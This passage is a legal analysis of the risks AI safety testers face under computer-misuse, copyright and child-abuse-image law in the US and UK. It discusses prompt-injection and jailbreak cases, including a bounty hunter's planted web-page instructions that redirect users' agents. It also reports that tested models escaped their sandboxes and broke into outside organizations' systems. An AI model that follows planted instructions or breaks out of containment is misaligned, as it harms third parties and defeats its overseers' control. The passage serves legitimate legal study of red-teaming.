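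In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, brought CFAA claims against a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged in its complaint that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks to get at OpenEvidence's trade secrets, including the system prompt. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway reached any nonpublic information, and that prompting through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. The court never had to rule on the motion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, and that OpenEvidence dropped the case to pursue its allegations in a separate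 suit against Doximity.

OpenEvidence's suit against Doximity got further. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's staff had used physicians' identification numbers to pose as doctors, then extracted confidential information through prompt injection. Doximity denied this and countersued for defamation and false advertising. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) reports that Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims proceed in January 2026, including the CFAA claim. The companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence, according to both that article and *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026).

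The January ruling offers only limited support for Kilovaty's view. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they could amount to a valid claim. Using another person's professional identity to get into a service for doctors also looks much more like passing a closed gate than a jailbreak does. The academic, who logs in as herself, could distinguish her case on that ground.

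### The UK offenses

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 contains no equivalent of *Van Buren*'s gates. Its three most relevant offenses are these:

| | What the person does | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data | Intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorized | 2 years |
| Section 3 | Does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorized, and intends to impair a computer, program or data, or is reckless about doing so | 10 years |
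| Section 3A | Makes, supplies or obtains an article for use in one of these offenses | Intends that use or, if supplying, believes it likely | 2 years |

Under section 1, "access" includes running a program, so a British prosecutor would not need to show that generated text was information already in the computer. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized, meaning that nobody entitled to control access "of the kind in question" had consented. English courts have not drawn a clear line between authorized and unauthorized access. In *DPP v Bignell*, the High Court held in 1997 that police officers who obtained vehicle records for private reasons, much as Van Buren did, had not committed the offense. Two years later, in a case about an American Express employee who opened accounts she had no authority to view, the House of Lords criticized the reasoning in *Bignell*,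 though not necessarily the result. A jailbreaker could argue that she had consent to run the model and merely misused it. The company could reply that its terms define the kind of access it allows. If she had read those terms, they would also help show that she knew her access was unauthorized.

Section 3 may reach further than the CFAA's damage offenses, because recklessness is enough and the impairment can be temporary. In *DPP v Lennon*, a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held in 2006 that an organization that accepts email does not consent to a flood of it meant to disrupt the organization. A company might similarly argue that accepting prompts does not mean consenting to ones meant to disable its safeguards. It would then have to persuade a court that giving one forbidden answer means a model is impaired, which is far from obvious.

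Section 3A covers supplying an "article" for use in an offense under the Act, so it matters to people who publish their methods. An article includes any data in electronic form, so a file of jailbreak prompts could be one. But the supplier must intend or expect people to use it for such an offense. If jailbreaking one's own account is not an offense, neither is supplying prompts for that purpose. None of the three sections makes an exception for good motives, though British ministers have considered a defense for security researchers.

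### A jailbreak, a ban and a planted instruction

The academic has a good defense under the CFAA as long as she uses her own active account. The company gave her access, her prompts damaged nothing, and *Van Buren* makes it hard to treat a forbidden use as a crime. The law is unsettled enough that a cautious university lawyer might still advise against it. In Britain she would have similar arguments but less legal authority to support them.

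If the company suspends her and she signs up again with a different email address to finish the study, her position is much worse. She knows that the company has withdrawn its permission, and she has got round a block aimed at her personally, much as Power did when it switched internet addresses. A recent case against the AI company Perplexity suggests that courts will apply the same reasoning to AI products. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), Perplexity's browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords, and Amazon alleged that it continued after Amazon had expressly revoked permission. The trial court found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, though a stay suspended the order during the appeal.

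The academic could reply that the chatbot is open to anyone who registers, and that suspending her for breaking the terms merely enforces those terms. A court might find this more persuasive if an automated system had suspended her without explanation than if she had received a lawyer's letter. In Britain, the suspension would make it much easier to prove that she knew her access was unauthorized. She would be far safer if she appealed the suspension or finished the work on an open-weight model.

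The bounty hunter planted text on a web page but never accessed the stranger's account himself. The stranger's agent did, with the stranger's permission, after reading a page it was allowed to read, so it is hard to say who accessed what. In a 2026 student article, *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna concludes that nobody passed through a closed gate, and that a strict reading of *Van Buren* therefore leaves a gap in the law. Albert and colleagues see a possible way round this in treating the innocent user as the attacker's tool, but they call the theory novel and are not sure that courts would accept it.

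A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), may fill much of the gap. Under it, anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as though he had. If the bounty hunter would have broken the law by logging in to the stranger's account and taking the same action, he may also be liable for making the agent do it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he willfully caused the act, which would be easier if he wrote text telling agents to forward their users' email than if he wrote text telling them to display a harmless message.

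If the agent deleted or altered the stranger's files, he might also face a charge under (a)(5)(A). He would argue that he never transmitted the text, because the stranger's agent fetched it. But in an earlier case, a court treated a company that placed cookies on people's computers as having knowingly caused a transmission.

British law applies more readily to his conduct. A person can commit the section 1 offense by using one computer to gain access to another, and need not have a particular target in mind. Under section 3, doing an act includes causing it to be done. He could have avoided most of this risk by running the agent himself, on his own account, and directing it to a page nobody else would visit.

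### When the model under test breaks in

In July 2026 the same question arose for AI companies. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The test environment's only link to the internet ran through another company's software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions there. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) adds that Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models at three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. By September it had disclosed a fourth case.

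A human employee who did this deliberately would plainly have violated the CFAA. The dispute is over whether anyone had the required intent. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest a charge under (a)(5)(B), because a company that disables safeguards and leaves a capable model connected to outside networks may be reckless. But recklessness in (B) concerns only the damage. The prosecutor must first show that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorization, and neither company appears to have wanted its models to enter anyone else's systems.

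The lawyers' best precedent is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But he did mean the program to spread to other people's computers, which the companies could say they had tried to prevent.

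Alston & Bird, another law firm, says the answer depends on what people told the agent to do and what they knew. Someone who instructs an agent to break into a system is responsible, as she would be if she had used any other tool. If the instructions were broad or vague, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable. It may also apply the doctrine of willful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. The firm thinks criminal intent would be hard to prove if nobody could have anticipated the agent's conduct, but easier if the operator had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. A company that runs such a test carelessly after July would struggle to claim that it had no warning.

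A company cannot blame the model. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports an August ruling that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA, though it can be hard to tell which person. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, but it did not change what the CFAA prohibits. An outside tester who studies agents faces the most risk when the agent has real tools and a live connection. She should be able to show what she told it to do, what she thought it could reach, and how she tried to contain it.

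### Section 1201

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats Section 1201, the copyright rule against circumventing digital barriers, as a separate risk from computer misuse law. Section 1201 prohibits both circumvention and supplying tools mainly designed for it. A person can violate it without infringing any copyright. A successful claimant can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, which adds up quickly in a study with thousands of attempts. Criminal liability requires willful conduct for commercial advantage or private gain.

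A company might argue that its model has memorized copyrighted books, that its safeguards keep users from accessing them, and that a jailbreak circumvents this protection. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a claim would succeed. The anti-circumvention statute covers measures that normally require some information or process to be applied, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a work. A refusal to discuss weapons does not control access to a copyrighted work. The company would also have to admit that its model contains copyrighted works, which it is probably denying in other lawsuits.

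Recent decisions on web scraping support the same conclusion. Sookman (2025) reports a New York ruling that ignoring robots.txt, a file websites use to tell automated programs to stay away, is not circumvention. In a California case, Google accused the scraping company SerpApi of bypassing the system that protects Google's search results. The judge dismissed the complaint because Google had not plausibly alleged that the system operated with the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. AI companies would have the same difficulty with safeguards they built for their own purposes.

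Researchers still wanted certainty. Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from Section 1201, and in the round that ended in 2024 it received a petition to exempt research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academics and HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, asked for the exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote in favor of protecting such research. Copyright owners' groups objected that the proposal was too broad and that its supporters had not produced enough evidence.

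The Copyright Office refused the exemption, for reasons that partly favored the researchers. It took the view that neither jailbreak prompts alone nor fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids its guardrails violates Section 1201. It also found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from AI platform companies. An exemption would not stop a company from suspending an account or enforcing its terms.

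Courts don't have to follow the Office's view, but a tester who only writes prompts can cite it in her defense. A researcher who has to break encryption would need to wait for the next round, due to end in 2027, unless an existing exemption for security research covers her work.

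## Sexual images that are illegal to create or possess

Whether a tester had permission decides most computer misuse cases, but permission does little to protect someone who generates a sexual image of a child, because the image itself is illegal. A research purpose also protects people less here than anywhere else in AI testing. An academic whose jailbreak produces text can count the outputs and delete them, but a crowdworker whose jailbreak produces such an image already has illegal material on his screen, and he may commit a further offense if he saves it to prove that the safeguard failed.

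### What US federal law covers

Two federal statutes matter most. 18 U.S.C. § 2252A prohibits child pornography, which most specialists now call child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and section 2256(8) defines it. Section 1466A prohibits obscene images of minors. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains that the First Amendment protects neither, but for different reasons. CSAM is unprotected because making it harms a child, and obscenity because courts consider it almost worthless. Together the statutes cover four kinds of image, and a minor is anyone under 18:

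- Section 2256(8)(A) covers photographs and videos that somebody made using a real minor.
- Section 2256(8)(B) covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor. It excludes drawings and cartoons.
- Section 2256(8)(C) covers images that somebody created or altered so that a recognizable real child appears in them. Lawyers call these morphed images.
- Section 1466A covers obscene depictions of any kind, including drawings and computer renderings. The minor need not exist.

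In each case the image must show sexually explicit conduct, which includes a lascivious display of the genitals. Nudity alone is not always enough.

For all of these offenses, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew she had the image and knew broadly what it showed, including that it showed a minor. They need not prove that she knew it was illegal or expected a jury to find it obscene. A tester who asks for something innocent and gets a criminal image has a good defense, at least if she deals with it promptly, but one who asked for the criminal image does not. Using a script may not protect her either. If she knows that some of the thousands of files it saved are probably illegal and avoids looking at them, a jury may treat that as knowledge.

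Under section 2252A(a)(7), making a morphed image is currently an offense only if the maker intends to distribute it. A tester who does not intend to distribute the image could still be charged with possession, or under section 1466A if the image is obscene.

For an image that only looks real, the accused has a defense if she can prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. It is unclear how this defense applies to images from a model trained on photographs of real children. Pfefferkorn argues that the First Amendment does not protect an image if the model's training data included actual abuse images. Most testers cannot inspect the training data, so they would struggle to prove that it contained no such images.

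According to Thorn, prosecutors use the CSAM statutes for images of real children, altered or not, and obscenity law for wholly generated images. Obscenity is harder to prove because, under *Miller v. California* (1973), the work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Pfefferkorn suggests this may be why prosecutors rarely used section 1466A. In December 2023 she found 138 federal decisions citing it, compared with 7,475 citing section 2252A.

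The *Miller* test concerns the work itself, and a researcher's test images do not obviously gain serious scientific value because she is writing a paper about filters. An argument that they have such value would depend on a jury treating the images and the study as a single work.

A first offense of receiving or distributing CSAM carries 5 to 20 years in prison, as does producing, receiving or distributing an obscene image of a minor. Possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the image shows a child under 12.

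### The defense for one or two images

Both statutes contain a defense that might seem to suit testers. Someone charged with possession can avoid conviction by proving that she had fewer than three images and that she promptly and in good faith either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. She must not have kept any or let anyone else see them.

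The defense is meant for people who come across an image and get rid of it. It does not apply to producing, receiving or distributing one. A tester loses the defense when she generates a third image. She also loses it if she sends the first one to the AI company's safety team, because only a law enforcement agency may have access to the image.

### From *Stanley* to *Anderegg*

The Constitution limits what the government can punish, but mostly in ways that don't help testers. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in the privacy of his home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court declined to extend this protection to sexual images of real children, reasoning that a ban on possessing them shrinks the market and so protects the victims.

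In 1996 Congress extended the definition of child pornography to computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors. The Supreme Court struck down this part of the definition in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It rejected four arguments from the government:

1. Offenders might use the images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government cannot ban material that is fit for adults because children might see it.
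2. The images might encourage offenders to abuse children. The Court found only a remote connection between the two.
3. Virtual images sustain the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, because if buyers accepted either kind, few producers would risk prison by abusing a real child.
4. Virtual images make it harder to prove that a real child appears in a picture. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

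The Court struck down wording in the 1996 law that also covered images that were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which depends on obscenity, and with the present wording on images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Pfefferkorn sees little difference between the present wording and the old. When she wrote in 2024, no court had ruled on whether the present wording was constitutional.

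The issue returned to court with the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that he used the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children who did not exist, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

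On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) contains the full opinion. The judges first decided whether *Stanley* applied. The government argued that it did not, partly because Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that his right to possess them had depended on where he kept them.

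The judges then considered whether obscene virtual images should fall under *Osborne* instead. The government conceded that no real child appeared in the images, and the judges found that it had offered only justifications that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. They had misgivings about applying that precedent to current technology, but considered themselves bound by it.

Two of the three judges added a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If models are trained on such images, demand for generated ones might increase demand for real ones. That would be an argument for applying *Osborne*, but the government had not made it in this appeal.

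In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also calls on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government normally has 90 days to ask the Court to hear a case. Here that period ran until late November, but an extension or a request for rehearing would lengthen it. Meanwhile, the ruling binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit's three states. It concerns possession at home, so it may not protect a researcher who keeps the same images in a university laboratory. The production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg remain.

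Other cases show that section 1466A is still dangerous. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over obscene anime images of minors. In June 2026, a jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as abused minors, according to the Justice Department (2026). He had also received CSAM of real children. Neither case involved a safety test, and a prosecutor might well decline to charge a genuine tester, but the statute doesn't require that.

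A bill now in Congress, the *Enhancing Necessary Federal Offenses Regarding Child Exploitation Act* (ENFORCE Act), would make it a crime to produce a morphed image even without intending to distribute it, with a minimum sentence of five years. It would also abolish the time limit for prosecuting section 1466A offenses and add them to the federal rules on sex offender registration. It makes no exception for research. The Senate passed the bill in December 2025, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still listed it as held at the desk in the House in late July 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since. It will lapse if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

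Congress has shown that it can write an exemption. The Safe Cloud Storage Act limits the liability of approved vendors that store such images for the police, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan Safe Cloud Storage Act advances to House for action* (2026). The president signed the act on December 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026). The act does not extend this protection to testers.

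### Blocked prompts and cached copies

A tester may commit an offense even if a safeguard blocks the request. Both federal statutes punish an attempt as severely as the completed crime. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step toward it. Submitting the request is probably such a step, because the tester has nothing left to do. The fact that a filter made success impossible is generally not a defense.

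She would do better to dispute intent. If she sent a single request expecting a refusal, she can say that she never meant to produce an image. That claim is much less convincing if she reworded the request until it worked, as red teamers usually do. English law is similar. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the accused must intend to commit the offense and do something "more than merely preparatory", but can be guilty even if the offense was impossible to commit.

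A browser may also keep copies of images that the user never chose to save. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a man responsible for images in his browser's cache because there was no evidence that he knew about the files or could control them. An AI researcher would find it harder than most people to claim that she didn't know about the cache. Images in her account history on a hosted service would be even easier to attribute to her, because she can reopen them whenever she likes.

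Section 2252A also covers anyone who knowingly accesses CSAM with intent to view it, so whether someone possessed the image matters less than it once did. Looking at an image on the company's server can be an offense. Deleting the image ends the possession but does not undo the offense of producing it.

### Why British law treats making differently from possession

Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it is an offense in England and Wales to make an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The offense does not require a real child, and the image only has to be indecent, which is a lower standard than obscene. *Stanley* has no British equivalent, so it does not matter whether the tester was at home.

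Whether she can rely on having a "legitimate reason" depends on what she did with the image:

| Conduct | Maximum sentence | Is a legitimate reason a defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | 10 years | No |
| Possessing one | 5 years | Yes |
| Possessing a prohibited image, such as an obscene drawing of a child | 3 years | Yes |
| Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a child sexual abuse image-generator (new offense) | 5 years | No |

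The gap goes back to the 1978 Act, which originally dealt with *taking* photographs. That required a real child in front of the camera, and it is hard to imagine a legitimate reason for doing it. Parliament added "making" and pseudo-photographs in 1994 without extending the defense. Courts then held that deliberately downloading an image counts as making one, and generating an image fits the word even more easily. A moderator who holds an illegal image for review may therefore have a defense, while the tester who generated it has none.

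*Atkins v DPP* (2000) concerned a university lecturer who said he had looked at such images for research. The High Court held that a legitimate reason was no defense to making them, even for an academic. It also held that he did not possess copies in a cache he knew nothing about. It accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but said courts should ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material. If an AI tester could have learned the same thing from lawful images, the prosecution could argue that she had an alternative.

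The law allows people to make these images where necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester might argue that repairing a filter prevents crime, but she would have to prove that she needed to make the image for that purpose. Parliament created a separate technology testing defence for authorized testers in 2026, so it probably did not think private researchers already had one.

Prohibited images are pornographic and obscene images of children that don't look like photographs. Because the offense covers possession, a legitimate reason is a defense. A researcher who tests whether a model will draw such cartoons is therefore in a better legal position than one who tests for realistic pictures, although she would still have to convince a jury that her reason was legitimate.

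The new offense, from the Crime and Policing Act 2026, covers the tool itself, whether or not anyone uses it. An image-generator is a "thing" made or adapted to create such images or make them easier to create. It can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. An ordinary general-purpose model would probably not qualify, even if someone could misuse it. But a researcher who fine-tunes a model to produce illegal images, to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, would have adapted it for that use. A file of prompts written to produce such images might also count.

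The accused has a defense if someone sent her the generator unasked and she did not keep it too long, or if she neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defenses cover crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, but not private research. Company directors who consent to the offense can be guilty along with the company, and the offense applies to British nationals and companies abroad. The Act has become law, but the official text of August 25, 2026 still showed the offense as not in force.

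### How text differs from images

The two US statutes apply only to visual depictions, so a written story about a fictional child is not CSAM under them, but it can still be obscene. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld convictions that rested partly on text-only emails. The defendant had used a computer at a state employment office, and the court held that *Stanley* did not protect him from laws on moving obscene material across state lines. A chatbot's answer also travels over the internet, so the same laws could in principle apply to sexual text that a tester elicits, although prosecutions over text alone are rare.

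The British offenses in the table also concern images or the means of making them. Text can be illegal if it gives guidance on sexually abusing children. The Crime and Policing Act will make it an offense to possess guidance on creating illegal images too, but this extension was also not in force in late August. A model's answer or a researcher's own notes on which prompts worked could contain such guidance. She may rely on a legitimate reason for possessing the text, so keeping it is less risky than making the image it describes. Canadian law is stricter because its definition of child sexual abuse material includes some written works.

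### Intimate deepfakes of adults

An intimate deepfake is an AI image that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish one online without that person's consent. If the person shown is an adult, the offense requires that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act does not punish creating the image, so a tester who makes one and publishes only the filter's failure rate does not commit this offense. The Act also exempts some disclosures made in good faith, including for a legitimate scientific purpose.

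In England and Wales, creating a sexual deepfake of an adult is itself an offense if the adult does not consent and the creator does not reasonably believe that they do. Asking for one is a separate offense, even if nobody makes it. Both offenses came into force in February 2026. The second would most clearly cover a client who tells a worker to make a deepfake of a named woman. It is less clear that typing a prompt counts as asking anyone. The accused has a defense if they prove that they had a reasonable excuse. Safety testing might qualify, but the accused would not know whether it did until trial.

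Unlike a tester of child-safety filters, a researcher who tests filters for sexual images of real adults can avoid the problem by getting consent. She can use her own face or those of adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the particular test. The results may not generalize well to photographs of celebrities, because a model may recognize famous people and refuse for that reason.

### The crowdworker and the student

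The crowdworker has the weakest legal position of the four testers. His written instructions show that he meant to produce the images, and the saved results show that he kept them. He cannot use the defense for one or two images, because he made more than two, kept them and let the vendor see them. *Stanley* would not help him much even if he worked at home, since the images reached him over the internet and he sent them on.

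If a crowdworker lives outside the United States, his own country's law may matter more than American law. If he elicits these images in England, he has made indecent pseudo-photographs, and he cannot rely on the client's approval because the "legitimate reason" defense does not apply. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in Germany the person who deliberately generates the images would be the main offender. Whoever is responsible for the model, including a researcher who published it, may be liable for supporting the offense, depending on factors such as how well the model blocks unlawful images. German criminal law does not punish companies, so the risk falls on individuals. The vendor and client may also be liable for instructing the worker, but that would not excuse him.

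The student's position depends on where she lives and what she makes. If she lives in Wisconsin and generates wholly fictional obscene images on her own computer at home, *Anderegg* bars the government from punishing her for possessing them. The government could still charge her with producing them, which carries a five-year minimum sentence. She could argue that a right to keep an image at home means little without a right to make it there, but the Seventh Circuit did not need to decide that.

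*Anderegg* would not protect even a student's possession of the images if she had fed the model a photograph of a real child. It also would not protect her if she handed in the images with her coursework, because that would be distribution. In England, she would be guilty of making the images as soon as the model produced them, if they looked like photographs. She can sensibly keep other categories of prohibited content in her project, but should leave this one out.

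### Lawful substitutes

Testers can learn something without producing an illegal image, for example by using Thorn's method of testing for children and nude adults separately. The adults must look clearly adult, because US and British law can both treat a fictional person as a child based on appearance.

A model with excellent safeguards and one with none could give identical results on these tests. Redmiles's filtering experiment also suggests that failing at one component does not prove that a model is safe.

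A company can test its prompt filter by disconnecting the image generator and recording which requests the filter blocks. No image can result, so the testers would have a strong answer to a charge of attempting to make one. An outsider usually cannot do this with a hosted service, where a request that gets past the filter goes straight to the generator. The test also does not cover the model's own refusals or any filter that checks finished images.

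Developers can test an output filter on lawful images to see whether it correctly recognizes children and nudity. They might also block a harmless combination in the same way as the illegal one and try to get around the block. But a filter may recognize each feature separately and miss the two together, and developers may have trained the model much more heavily against the illegal combination than against the harmless one. These substitute tests can therefore make the safeguards look better or worse than they are, and developers can't tell which without a direct test.

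## Legal permission to test for illegal sexual images

A government can permit testers to request illegal images directly, and Britain has started to do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, lets ministers give chosen testers a defense to offenses they would otherwise commit.

### How the British power works

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has the heading "technology testing defence", but it does not itself give anyone a defense. It gives the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, the power to create one. A tester would have protection only after four things had happened:

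1. The minister makes regulations that create a defense to particular offenses. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft.
2. The minister authorizes the tester. Parliament has no say in who is chosen.
3. The tester does something that counts as a technology testing activity. Its purpose must be to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to test whether anyone could use it to create such material.
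4. The tester meets any conditions attached to the authorization.

The first purpose in step 3 suits an investigator examining a tool that offenders have built, and the second suits a company checking whether its ordinary image generator can produce illegal images. Activities "in connection with" a test also count, so a defense could probably cover storing an image or sending it to a colleague to check, as well as typing the prompt.

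The regulations may let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. They may also make breaching a condition a crime punishable only by a fine. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that ministers wanted to leave these details to regulations because AI changes quickly and they might need to authorize new testers at short notice.

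The Act leaves open whether a tester who breaches a condition would lose the defense as well as pay a fine. If so, deleting a file a day late could expose her to the full penalty for making an indecent image. The Act also doesn't specify whether the tester would have to prove the defense or the prosecution would have to disprove it.

The power extends to the whole United Kingdom. UK ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities about regulations on matters that those authorities control, but do not need their consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that one of its committees questioned the UK and Scottish governments about this power. The committee complains more generally that the Scottish Parliament has no formal way to examine legislation that UK ministers make in this way.

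### Which offenses a defense could cover

Section 112 lists the offenses. For England and Wales they fall into these groups:

| Material | Conduct a defense could cover |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Making, distributing or possessing them |
| Prohibited images of children, such as obscene drawings | Possessing them |
| Child sexual abuse image-generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying them |
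| Guidance on sexually abusing children | Possessing it |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating a deepfake, asking for one, or sharing an image |
| Extreme pornography, and pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Possessing it and, for strangulation or suffocation, publishing it |
| Obscene or indecent material in general | Publishing it, or sending it over a public network |

The first entry is the most valuable for testers, because a legitimate reason is no defense to making an indecent image of a child. The entry on image-generators would help researchers who fine-tune models to test their safeguards. The lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland are similar but shorter, and Northern Ireland's has no offense about intimate images of adults.

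None of the three lists includes terrorism offenses, so a defense could not cover a tester who elicits extremist propaganda. Ministers can amend the lists by regulation, again with the approval of both Houses. The wording of that power seems to let them add terrorism offenses, but the government justified the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images.

The defense doesn't cover computer misuse either. A developer testing its own system doesn't need it to, because the developer can authorize the access, but an outsider might. Suppose ministers authorized a charity to test a hosted image generator, and the company that runs it objected. The charity would have a defense for the images it made, but the company could still close the charity's account, sue it for breach of contract or allege unauthorized access. The charity would therefore need the company's permission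 as well as the government's, unless it tested an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Waiting for regulations

The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it. On November 28, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* (2026) listed one set of regulations under the Act, on reports of intimate images by "trusted flaggers". The list shows only current business, but testing regulations would have needed a vote in each House, and there is no sign of either vote or of any authorized tester. For now, a developer in London who makes an illegal image to test a filter has no more protection than before the Act.

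Ministers have indicated whom they might authorize to test. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds child abuse images online and has them removed. The UK Government memorandum adds that a minister could authorize officials in the Home Office (the interior ministry) or another department.

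### Permission or duty

The bill originally let ministers authorize tests only to investigate child sexual abuse image-generators. In November 2025 the government proposed the broader power. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that it would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and other forms of child sexual abuse such as advice on grooming. He told the House that public safety organizations faced the same legal risk as developers, and that testing could help a company find its models' weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs" (debate published by Parallel Parliament).

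Children's charities welcomed the proposal but thought it was too weak. In BBC News' *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025), Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a child protection charity, said that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to use the new provision. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) called for compulsory testing before an AI system goes on the market.

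The argument for a duty to test is that a company may prefer not to know whether its model makes illegal images. If it tests and finds that the model does, it has to pay for a fix and perhaps delay a release. A company that never tests avoids both, at least until the public finds out. Permission helps only companies that already want to test.

In March 2026, Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, proposed an amendment to the bill that would have made companies assess the risk that their services could produce child sexual abuse material and reduce any risk they found within 14 days. She described the government's measure as "permission, not obligation", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the official record of the debate. Another member argued that a legal duty would also help parents who sued a company for damages.

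An opposition speaker asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did a superficial one. The government had earlier argued that the proposal would overburden regulators and duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content. Hanson asked Kidron to withdraw the proposal in favor of a government amendment to bring more AI services under that Act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's amendment covered only chatbots, so it would not apply to other generative models.

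Sections 111 and 112 do not require anyone to test. When asked about compulsory testing in January 2026, a junior technology minister said that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A duty to test would make the missing regulations more urgent, because Parliament could hardly require a company to run a test that is a crime. Without a defense, companies would have to meet the duty with lawful substitute tests, which can miss a model's ability to produce illegal sexual images.

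### What the Grok scandal changed

A scandal in January 2026 strengthened the campaign for a duty. People used Grok on the social network X to make and share sexual images of real people without their consent, and some of the images involved children. Hansard's *Social Media* (2026) records that by January 14 the communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation, and the government was about to bring the new offenses on creating and requesting deepfakes into force.

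The government had proposed the British testing defence two months before the scandal, but the scandal changed what politicians asked for. Before January they mostly discussed how to let developers test legally. Afterwards, several members of the Lords cited Grok as proof that companies would not protect people unless the law required it.

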